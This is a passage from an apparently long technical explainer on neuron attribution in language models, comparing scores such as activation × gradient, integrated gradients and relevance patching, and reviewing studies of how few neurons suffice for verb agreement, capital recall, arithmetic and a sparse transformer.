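| Activation | 8.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1 forward pass |
| Normalised activation | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 forward pass, plus statistics from other text |
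| Gradient | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Activation × gradient | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Around 10 forward and backward passes, if many neurons move together |
| Zero ablation | 0.16 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 458,752 forward passes |

Ranking by activation puts A first, although removing A changes almost nothing. A is very active, but its output vector has little effect on the choice between "are" and "is". Normalised activation, the gradient and activation × gradient all put B first.

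C matters most, but activation × gradient gives it a score of zero. Its activation is 3.0, and slightly raising or lowering that value makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. Removing C lowers the logit difference by 2.0. This can happen when C helps an attention head attend to the subject, and the head already puts nearly all its attention there. Integrated gradients averages the slope as the activation goes from zero to 3.0. The slope is 2.0 over the first third of that path and zero over the rest, so the average is 0.67, and multiplying by the activation of 3.0 gives a score of 2.0.

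(In this example the neurons don't interact, so the integrated gradients are exact even if all three move together.)

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) gets around flat gradients in a different way. *RelP* (2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. RelP runs the model normally but changes how the gradient passes back through certain steps. Arora and colleagues freeze three things at the values they had on the prompt:

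- the attention pattern, meaning how much each token attends to each other token
- the scale that the model divides by when it normalises a vector
- the part of the SiLU function that decides how much of its input gets through

The score is then the activation times the gradient of this "replacement model":

RelP = *h* × ∂*m*(replacement)/∂*h*

Normalisation shows why freezing helps. Doubling the length of the vector entering a normalisation step leaves the output the same, so the ordinary gradient in that direction is zero, even though removing the vector would change the output. With the scale frozen, the step multiplies the vector by a constant, so the gradient reflects the vector's contribution to the output.

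The multiplication in SwiGLU is a further complication because both numbers depend on the input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but input times gradient gives 6 to each, for a total of 12. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each such multiplication, so each number gets 3. Without it, credit would double every time it passed back through an MLP block. A path through five blocks would be counted 32 times, and neurons in early layers would look far too important.

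With the half rule, every layer's scores add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues call this property "completeness", but it is unrelated to the completeness score for circuits.

RelP measures a narrower effect than ablation does. It estimates how much of the output came through a neuron, treating the attention pattern and the other frozen values as constants. If a neuron's only effect is to make a later attention head attend to "keys" instead of "cabinet", its RelP score is zero.

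This seems to be a good trade for subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues found that RelP reached a given level of faithfulness with fewer neurons than integrated gradients in almost every comparison, using about a tenth of the computation. The advantage may be smaller for larger components. On a benchmark where the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's was 0.08 for both RelP and the ordinary gradient, and 0.10 for a version of integrated gradients.

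### Scores from paired prompts

All of these scores can also use a second prompt as the baseline instead of zero. With *x* as "The keys to the cabinet" and *x*′ as "The key to the cabinet":

Contrastive score = [*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)] × ∂*m*/∂*h*

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the formula as two filters. The difference in activation picks out neurons that respond to singular versus plural, and the gradient picks out neurons that can affect the verb. A neuron scores highly only if it does both. The score estimates the effect of swapping in the neuron's value from the other sentence, and computing it requires one extra forward pass. Neuron A probably has nearly the same activation in both sentences, so its score would be about zero. Like activation swapping, the score also misses neurons that make the model predict a verb at all.

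Researchers also have to choose which prompt to measure the gradient on. Arora and colleagues use the original prompt, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the altered one. The choice can greatly change the score of a neuron like C. Suppose its activation is 0.5 in the singular sentence, and swapping that value into the plural sentence lowers the logit difference by 1.0. The gradient in the plural sentence is zero, so the contrastive score is zero and misses this effect. With the gradient from the singular sentence, which is 2.0, the score is 2.5 × 2.0 = 5.0, five times the size of the actual effect.

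For real neurons, the top of the ranking seems to be less sensitive than this. Yao and colleagues computed RelP scores in Pythia-1b with both a zero baseline and a paired one. The top 50 neurons were in the same order, and the two lists of the top 1,024 shared 944. They normally stop the gradient from passing through other MLP blocks, so that a neuron gets credit only for routes through attention and the residual stream. When they removed this restriction, the new ranking shared 42 of its top 50 neurons with the original, but only 356 of its top 1,024. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions from a neuron's place in the middle of such a ranking, even when the top looks stable.

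### Which scores find neurons that matter

Shilov and colleagues made the largest comparison of these scores on ordinary text. They ran their search for neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B eight times, each time with a different score. Each run used its score to select the top five neurons per layer on a million prompts, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. They tested the groups on about 852,000 prompts, counting a prompt if at least one group passed the tests described earlier.

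| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts on which a group passed |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, for the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Normalised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Groups with shuffled membership | 2.91% |
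| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Normalised activation alone | 2.53% |

Ranking neurons by activation times gradient has more than three times the success rate of ranking by activation alone. It also does clearly better than ranking by gradient alone, so activation contributes something too.

Shilov and colleagues made the table's shuffled groups by taking groups that had passed on at least one prompt and exchanging members between groups within each layer. These neurons had therefore already ranked near the top on activation × gradient, which makes them a stronger baseline than random neurons, so the table doesn't show that activation is worse than chance. The tests may also favour activation × gradient, the winning score, because they set neurons to zero and measure the change in the model's own prediction, which is roughly what that score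 estimates. The ranking might be different with mean ablation. The comparison also covers the whole search, including the grouping, so an activation score could do badly because it produces poor groups, even if some of the individual neurons matter.

A smaller test, on neurons already known to do addition, avoids the grouping step. Other researchers had used a much more laborious method to identify these neurons in layer 18, which add both in sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues took the 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average activation × gradient. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons for sums, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months, and 14 of 15 for weekdays. A random 40 out of 14,336 would usually include none. Still, the top 40 left out more than a third of the neurons for sums.

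*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) also found that high activation was a poor way to pick neurons, in tests of Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. They boosted or suppressed the selected neurons, then divided the change in the probability of the right answer by the change on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect unrelated questions just as much. Neurons picked by high activation had ratios of 1.0 to 1.1, while random neurons ranged from 0.55 to 2.0. Neurons picked by a version of integrated gradients had ratios of 1.1 to 6.5.

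Much of the full method's improvement came from down-weighting or excluding neurons that scored highly on many questions, rather than from gradients. The method multiplied each neuron's attribution score by log[*N* / (*n* + 1)], where *N* is the number of questions and *n* is the number on which the neuron scored highly, and excluded neurons that still appeared on many questions. This raised the ratios to between 4.4 and 41.2. Many of the top-ranked neurons were apparently there for every question, because they promote things like option letters and common words. These neurons affect the output but don't help explain why the model chose a particular answer.

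### Stable rankings that fail

Some researchers judge a selector by whether it gives the same ranking on different samples of text. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared this kind of stability with a direct test. (Their paper also covers refusals, which come up later under redundancy.)

They use "neuron" to mean a row of a weight matrix, which is a different unit from an MLP neuron. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows. Two thirds of them correspond to MLP neurons, with two rows per neuron, because zeroing either vector, *u* or *g*, in the SwiGLU formula sets the neuron's activation to zero. The remaining rows belong to attention or produce the coordinates of the MLP output.

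Their test is simple. They rank all the rows in the model, zero the lowest-ranked 30%, and measure perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. If the selector is right that these rows are unimportant, perplexity should stay low. They also zero the highest-ranked 30%, which should do more damage. They tried seven selectors on five models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where "stability" is the rank correlation between scores from 8 and from 128 text samples:

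| Selector | Score for a row | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Average of the LRP and integrated gradients ranks | 0.945 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient over 16 steps | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | Relevance passed back from the output | 0.913 | 830 |
| Mean activation | Average size of the row's output | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda | Sum of weight sizes times typical input sizes | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
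| Random | Random number | – | 762,286 |
| Magnitude | Average size of the weights | Uses no text | about 1,050,000 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, but the rows it ranked lowest included some that the model needs. Its perplexity of 139,874 is worse than guessing uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Wanda, a score from research on shrinking models, was even more stable and did even worse. The stability makes sense because a row's typical activity depends mostly on its weights and changes little from one text to another. The magnitude score doesn't use any text, so its ranking never changes, and it did worst in the table. A selector with a stable ranking measures something consistently, but it may not be measuring importance.

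The attribution methods had much lower perplexities than the other four selectors in all five models, but perplexity makes some of them look better than they are. The intact 8B model averaged 67% accuracy on eight standard tasks. Zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows reduced this to 39% for the consensus, 38% for integrated gradients and 29% for LRP, compared with 32% for rows chosen at random. The model was badly damaged in every case, and LRP's lower perplexity did not bring higher accuracy than random selection.

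LRP also did worse than one of the controls, in which Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows but took the same number from each layer as LRP had. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own selection. For integrated gradients, the same control gave 1,301, compared with 98 for the real selection. This suggests that integrated gradients identified the right rows, whereas LRP's advantage over random selection in this test may have come entirely from choosing the right layers. Zeroing only the rows that both methods ranked low did the least damage, with a perplexity of 10.7, although this overlap also contains fewer rows than either method's list.

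Removing the highest-ranked rows is less informative, since zeroing a random 30% of rows already destroys most of these models. The paper reports values in the millions and higher, and differences between values that large don't mean much.

### Activation as a first look

At the extremes of the ranking, activation does seem to carry some information about which rows matter, but it carries much less in between. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the 5% of rows with the highest mean activation raised perplexity from 16.5 to 298,000, compared with 15,100 for a random 5%. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the least active 5% left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, though the model collapsed once the share went past 10%.

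The audit may also underrate activation as a score for MLP neurons, because it scores the two rows separately. A gate row with a large negative output counts as very active, but SiLU maps that output to nearly zero, so the neuron itself is barely active.

The evidence gives little reason to believe that the most active neurons on a prompt are the ones that produced the output, but there are still good reasons to look at activations first. They require no backward pass or choice of metric, which helps when the researcher doesn't yet know which part of the output to study. They are also necessary for describing what a neuron responds to. And a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so zero-ablating it has no effect, though mean-ablating it could if the neuron is usually active.

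### Where attribution fails

Attribution scores are better evidence, but they are still estimates. Zhang and Wang compared activation difference × gradient with direct intervention in models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly for attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% for sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store" and 53% for factual recall. Across all models and tasks, it ranged from 7% to 69%.

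Errors of this size can keep an important component out of a small set. Attribution underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4. The head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have missed it.

The errors come mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change. Zhang and Wang measured this with the second derivative of the metric, which shows how quickly the slope itself changes. If δ is the change in activation, a better estimate for a single neuron is:

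Effect ≈ δ × slope + ½ × δ² × second derivative

When the second term is large compared with the first, the original score is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, flagging components whose second term was at least 30% as large as the first caught 89% of the cases with a relative error above 50%. But this flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang found that adding the second term reduced the error by 72–90% for attention heads but only 2–7% for neurons, which they measured after the nonlinear function, as most of the work discussed here does. They take this to mean that the output depends almost linearly on these activations, so there is less to correct. That fits the good results of activation × gradient above. There could still be neurons like C, though, and the correction would add nothing on C's plateau because the second derivative is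 also zero there. Splitting the change into several smaller steps, which Zhang and Wang also tried, would eventually reach the part of the path where C has an effect.

Attribution can also miss neurons whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a neuron adds 2.0 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 1.9 through its influence on later layers, its total effect is 0.1. An error of 10% in either part is larger than that, so the estimate could easily have the wrong size or sign. *AtP* (2024) breaks up the cancellation by blocking the gradient at a later layer. This helped considerably with the neurons that the ordinary score had underestimated most. Of three large misses that it corrected, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain every miss.

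A more basic limitation of all these methods is that they score neurons individually, whereas an explanation needs a set that works together. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* learns a ranking for this purpose. At each training step, it picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring components, and replaces the others with their values from a paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve more of the behaviour. This produces a single ranking that should work for sets of any size. *Matryoshka attribution* also proves that after one training step, the scores are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, so the method can be seen as refining integrated gradients.

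The method in *Matryoshka attribution* leads a public benchmark for finding circuits with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. But this score is the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, so 5.6 means that the circuits greatly exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer. The benchmark also gives most of its weight to large circuits. *Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges both problems and adds a measure that gives higher scores to small circuits that favour the right answer. On that measure, the standard version sometimes scored slightly lower than integrated gradients, depending on the type of component, and a version trained more on small sets scored higher. Since the method optimises for behaviour after ablation, it could also produce circuits that work differently from the model, as pruning sometimes does.

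When the researchers compared whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the learned ranking and the weaker gradient methods gave largely similar results for which attention heads mattered, but clearly different ones for the MLP blocks, which contain the neurons.

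## How few neurons have been enough in measured cases

To find how many neurons are enough to produce a behaviour, researchers rank the neurons, keep the top *k*, ablate the others, and increase *k* until the behaviour returns. Published counts range from fewer than ten neurons to several thousand. Some of this variation reflects real differences between behaviours, but much of it comes from differences in how much of the model each test ablates and how much of the output must be preserved.

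### Verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Subject-verb agreement has probably had the most careful test. Arora and colleagues took four types of sentence from an existing benchmark:

| Type | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
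| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each type they used 300 training pairs. Each pair consists of a sentence and a copy whose subject is switched between singular and plural, so that the other verb form becomes correct. They averaged each neuron's attribution score over these pairs, kept the neurons with the highest averages, and replaced the activations of the other MLP neurons with their means. Then they measured the logit difference on 40 pairs they had not used to select neurons. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four types.

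In the completeness test, the remaining neurons recovered almost none of the preference for "are". This rules out the situation in the earlier made-up example, where the set and the remaining neurons could each recover most of it.

Each of the 200 is a neuron at a particular token position. A five-word sentence has more than two million such neuron-position pairs, so the set is less than 0.01% of them. But attention kept working normally, and the metric compares two forms of the same verb, so the 200 account only for the MLP neurons' part in choosing "have" over "has".

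The result doesn't seem to depend on matched pairs. When Arora and colleagues scored the neurons using only the original sentences and a baseline of zero, hidden activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other neuron-based representations. Hidden activations also kept their advantage over MLP outputs in two Gemma-2 models from Google.

Part of the reason may be that the attribution scores of hidden activations have a wider spread and more outliers than those of MLP outputs, so the top few add up to more of the total effect. They are also distributed fairly evenly across layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two layers.

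Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with SAE features, since many researchers had assumed that a small circuit would need such features. Circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons with integrated gradients, but the two were about equally small at the same faithfulness with RelP. The comparison was fairly favourable to SAEs, because the researchers let a circuit include the SAE's entire reconstruction error as a single extra item. It covered only a few families of SAEs, so better SAEs might still give smaller circuits than neurons do.

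A list of 200 neurons can identify those that determine the verb, but explaining how they work together takes a much larger set of connections. To find out which connections matter, Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections between them, and removed the connections with the lowest scores. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

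The list does show roughly where the computation happens. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the high-scoring neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers, and several respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the high-scoring neurons are mostly in the last few layers. One in layer 29 responds just before forms of "be". Attention presumably carries the information from the first group to the second.

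### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement depends on one property of one word. Arora and colleagues also tested harder questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They had no natural wrong answer to compare with, so their metric was the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens. They kept every neuron with a RelP score of at least 0.5% of this sum, except for 12 neurons they had excluded by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions.

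This cut-off gave the 257 neurons mentioned earlier, and a lower one would have given a longer list. The researchers tested the neurons only by steering, so 257 doesn't measure how few neurons are enough to produce "Austin".

For the steering test, they took the six groups described earlier, with 23 neurons in all, and multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4 to see whether the model's top answer changed:

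| Group | Neurons | Layers | What they respond to | Did the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Capitals, in one case Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | States and statehood, in one case only in English | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas | Yes, to capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Contexts that involve the word "capital" | Yes |
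| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | In one case, words ending in "un" | Yes |

The Texas result is the most convincing, because suppressing the group changed one step of the reasoning and did not change the others. The model still answered with a state capital, but for the wrong state. Other researchers had earlier found the same six steps in a different model, using a different method.

The result for the "state" group is harder to interpret. Perhaps the model barely needs the word "state" once it has "capital" and "Texas", or perhaps other neurons carry the same information. The successes also deserve some caution. Arora and colleagues chose a multiplier for each group separately, and a multiplier of −4 reverses a neuron's contribution and quadruples it, which is a much bigger change than switching the neuron off.

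Milder changes to the layer 23 neuron described earlier, with factors between 0 and 2, could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions. This neuron has the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group, and its automatically generated description is the word "is" when the text is about state capitals. It can determine whether the model answers "Austin" or "Texas", but the model must first get from Dallas to Texas to give either answer, and other parts of the model do that.

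### Looking for groups without choosing a task

Both of these cases began with a task that the researchers had chosen, perhaps because they expected it to have a small circuit. This makes it hard to know how typical the results are. Shilov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They looked for groups of neurons that often matter together in ordinary text, and only afterwards asked what the groups do. Their search in Llama-3.1-8B had four steps:

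1. Take ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about 500,000 from more specialised sources. Score every neuron at the last token of each prompt by activation × gradient, and note the top five in each layer. The search leaves out the last two layers, where the scores are less concentrated on a few neurons.
2. Build a network in which each neuron is a point. Connect two neurons if they appear in the top five on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
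3. Divide the network into groups with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters of closely connected points. Do this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pool the results. Keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the groups on a further ten million prompts.

The second step has to correct for how often each neuron appears, because two neurons that are important on many prompts will often appear together by chance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two neurons each appear on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together on about 10 prompts, give or take 3. If they appear together on 40, that is more than 9 standard deviations above chance, which is over the threshold of 8. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts would appear together on about 100,000 by chance. If they appeared together on 101,000, that would be less than 4 standard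 deviations above chance, and the search would not connect them.

Shilov and colleagues also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are in the top five on more than 20% of all prompts. They count a group as explaining a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers. Every ablation sets activations to zero, and only at the last token:

| Test | What they ablate in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
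|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Every neuron except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | Every neuron except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The layer necessity test keeps groups from passing the sufficiency test trivially. On many prompts, removing a layer's MLP neurons at the last token has little effect on the model's prediction, so any group in that layer, even an empty one, would look sufficient. The second and third tests both keep the always-on neurons, so the difference between their results comes from the group.

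### Six neurons after "an"

The clearest example is the group of six vowel neurons described earlier, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The larger group to which they belong passed the three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an". This shows that the group does little else, but not that it works on most occurrences of "an". The 8,000 prompts mentioned earlier provide that check, because Shilov and colleagues drew them without looking at whether the group had passed on them. A third ablation, which leaves only the always-on neurons, puts the two earlier medians in context:

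| What they ablated in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Everything except the six and four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| Only the six | 4.99 |
| Everything except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |

Removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's original top prediction by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Keeping the six and removing the others changed it by only 0.08. Six neurons chosen at random had almost no effect in most cases.

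Removing six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all 86,016, probably because other neurons in these layers make words that don't fit after "an" more likely. Without the six, nothing in these layers counteracts that effect, whereas removing nearly all the neurons also eliminates it. For example, the intact model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential" (75%). Without the six, its top prediction was "crucial" (33%), which makes sense but can't follow "an".

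In this example, the rest of the model supplies words that suit the sentence, such as "essential" and "crucial", and the six neurons shift the prediction towards those that start with a vowel. Together with the always-on neurons, the six are enough to make this shift in their six layers, but not to produce "essential". They are partly interchangeable, since removing any one of them from the group changes very little.

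### What 10.3% coverage means

Some small group of neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Attention, the always-on neurons, the other layers and every neuron at earlier tokens kept working, so this doesn't mean that small groups explain a tenth of the model's predictions.

Coverage falls as the requirement gets stricter:

| Largest group allowed | Layers in which the group has to pass at once | Share of prompts |
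|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

The small drop from one layer to four is encouraging because it shows that most successes don't depend on a single layer. But even when a group passes in exactly twelve layers, the test leaves the other twenty untouched. Arora and colleagues tested their agreement circuits with a much broader ablation, though only on short template sentences and only for a choice between two words.

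The shuffled groups described earlier covered about 3% of prompts, probably those where one neuron in the group can account for most of the behaviour by itself. The remaining 7 or so percentage points seem to depend on which neurons are grouped together.

To get a sense of what the groups do, Shilov and colleagues gave a language model up to 100 examples for each of 5,281 groups and had it assign each group to a class. They looked only at groups from the single best setting of the Leiden algorithm that had passed on at least ten prompts:

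| Class | Example | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Promoting "each" in "each other" (6 neurons) | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Holding down "fraction" (2 neurons) | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis (32 neurons) | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | "Is" or "are" after "there" (9 neurons) | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a word that the tokeniser has split | 8.0% | 6.0% |
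| Topic | Vocabulary about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Copying a file name from the prompt (7 neurons) | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | – | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The labels are illustrative, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some may be wrong or too broad, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. Most of the successes involve fixed phrases, punctuation, grammar and adjustments to single words. Groups from this one setting covered 5.7% of all prompts, so retrieval and computation account for less than 0.2% of all prompts. Retrieval and computation include recalling facts, copying and arithmetic, which are closer to what people usually have in mind when they ask why a model gave a particular answer.

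The optimistic reading of these results is that small sets are real. The search that found the groups didn't target any particular behaviour, and the groups passed on new prompts and did far better than shuffled groups. This makes it hard to dismiss the vowel neurons as an accident of how someone chose the sentences.

On the pessimistic reading, an enormous search found nothing for about 90% of prompts, even though a group only had to account for one layer. However, failing to find a group doesn't show that the prediction depends on many neurons. Some of the reasons have to do with the search:

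- It ignores neurons that matter only at earlier tokens, such as ones that read the numbers in "2+5=" before the model reaches the equals sign.
- At each setting, the Leiden algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group, so a neuron that takes part in two mechanisms ends up in the wrong place for at least one of them.
- A single group has to do all the work of a layer. If the layer checks grammar and also completes a phrase, two small groups might explain it together, but neither would pass alone.
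- If no tested set of layers changes the prediction enough when ablated, the prompt counts as unexplained however few neurons matter.

It's hard to tell how much a better search would help. Shilov and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the data and settings. But going from six settings to fourteen raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%, and a version of the search with a tenth as many prompts had already reached 9.94%. Adding more settings or prompts therefore probably wouldn't raise coverage far beyond 10%. A search that handles several tokens or overlapping groups might, but until someone tries it, we don't know how many of the other 90% of predictions need many neurons and how many depend on a few that the search missed.

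### Arithmetic takes thousands

The figures for arithmetic are much larger, although *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which reports them, also describes the neurons as sparse. The paper studies prompts like "226 - 68 =" in Llama3-8B, using only problems that the model solves correctly and in which both numbers and the answer are single tokens. For each of the four operations, it uses 100 prompts to find the neurons and 100 to test them.

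They first located the layers that produce the answer. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's internal state at the last token. They then measured the effect of swapping in each neuron's activation from another problem, and kept the neurons with the largest effects. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness, but over 16 layers this comes to about 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for an operation were unique to it.

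Nikankin and colleagues needed so many neurons because the model appears to subtract using what they call a bag of heuristics rather than a compact procedure. Each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when it falls within a certain range, or when the two numbers are the same. The answer 158 can get the highest total if it fits more of these patterns than any other number, even though no single neuron of this kind picks it out.

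An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such pattern. To check that the patterns matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and by less on problems that didn't fit. They say the drop wasn't larger partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several patterns that a problem fits lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from patterns it doesn't fit. In a second model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from patterns the problem fits was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

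Explaining one problem takes fewer neurons than explaining a whole operation. A set for subtraction has to include heuristics for every range and every last digit, and most of these contribute little to "226 - 68 =". The figure of 25 neurons per layer is how many must be disabled to break an answer, but nobody has shown that those neurons could produce the answer without the others.

In this work, a circuit can also get the answer wrong and still have a nearly perfect faithfulness score. The score uses the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, rescaled so that ablating everything gives 0 and the full model gives 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the ratio is 0.50 with everything ablated and 1 in the full model. If the circuit gives the right answer, 158, a logit of 19.6 and another number a logit of 20, it prefers the wrong number by about 1.5 to 1. Its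 ratio is still 0.98, so its faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran a similar test on three Llama-3 models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using neurons that rank highly whether a problem is written in symbols, words or Python code. In the 8B model, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to its ceiling for addition and subtraction. For multiplication and division, faithfulness rose more gradually as they added neurons.

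This test leaves attention and the first 16 layers intact, but its baseline ablates both. An empty set of neurons could therefore score above zero, because the score includes whatever the intact parts contribute. The comparison with random neurons is more informative, since the same parts are intact in both cases. The shared neurons consistently beat random sets of the same size.

Some parts of arithmetic seem to involve very few neurons. Arora and colleagues ran the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that contribute only when the answer has a particular last digit. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. For example, when they compared a random sum whose answer ends in 1 with a random sum whose answer doesn't, a neuron in layer 21 had a higher attribution score on the first 99.9% of the time. Using the same search,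 they found nothing comparable for remainders after dividing by 3 or 7, which have no role in decimal addition.

Shilov and colleagues found an addition group with only eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19. In a text with 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the group helps the model give the number of remaining cases as "three". This is compatible with the figure of 3,200, because the eight neurons only have to stand in for two layers on the prompts where they pass, while the 3,200 have to stand in for 16 layers on every kind of problem for one operation.

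### A model built to have small circuits

All of these models were trained without any pressure to keep circuits small. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model with such pressure. It has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and at every token it sets all but the eight most active neurons in each layer to zero. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

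The study's main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" at a probability of 98%. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability, then built up a set gradually, keeping several of the best candidate sets at each step. When all but 11 neurons were set to zero, the model kept about 95% of its original probability for "eat". When only those 11 were set to zero, it kept about 20%. Removing 11 random neurons left the probability almost unchanged.

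Some of the 11 neurons respond to words such as "something" and "to", and others respond to hunger or to a named character. The neurons in later layers promote verbs and finally "eat". When Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and the model gave more probability to unrelated verbs such as "spin".

They repeated this on 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95% of the original probability. The exception was "paper". The median was 12 neurons, and the number ranged from 3 for "mirror" to 49 for "door". The three neurons for "mirror" are sufficient, but they aren't the only sufficient set, since the model kept about 90% of its original probability when the researchers removed them.

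These circuits cover all five layers and preserve the probability of an actual word, which is a stronger requirement than preserving a choice between two verb forms. But the 11 neurons aren't directly comparable with the 200 for verb agreement, for two reasons. First, only 40 neurons are active at each token, or at most about 400 over the prompt's ten words, and setting the inactive ones to zero changes nothing. The 11 therefore come from a few hundred candidates rather than 40,960. Second, Korznikov and colleagues tested each set on the same prompt they used to choose it, whereas the agreement circuits had to work on new sentences.

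An experiment with the same model may help explain why ordinary models might need larger sets. Korznikov and colleagues trained a normal MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks with 8,192. Each original neuron was spread mainly over about 20 neurons in the smaller block, and each neuron in the smaller block mixed about 150 of the original ones. If ordinary models pack their neurons in a similar way, a mechanism that takes 11 neurons in the sparse model could easily take a hundred or more in a normal one, and nearly all of these would also be doing other things. But this was a single block from a very small model, trained only to copy another block, so the result shows that such packing can happen but doesn't show how common it is in a model like Llama.

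## Necessity, redundancy and rival sets

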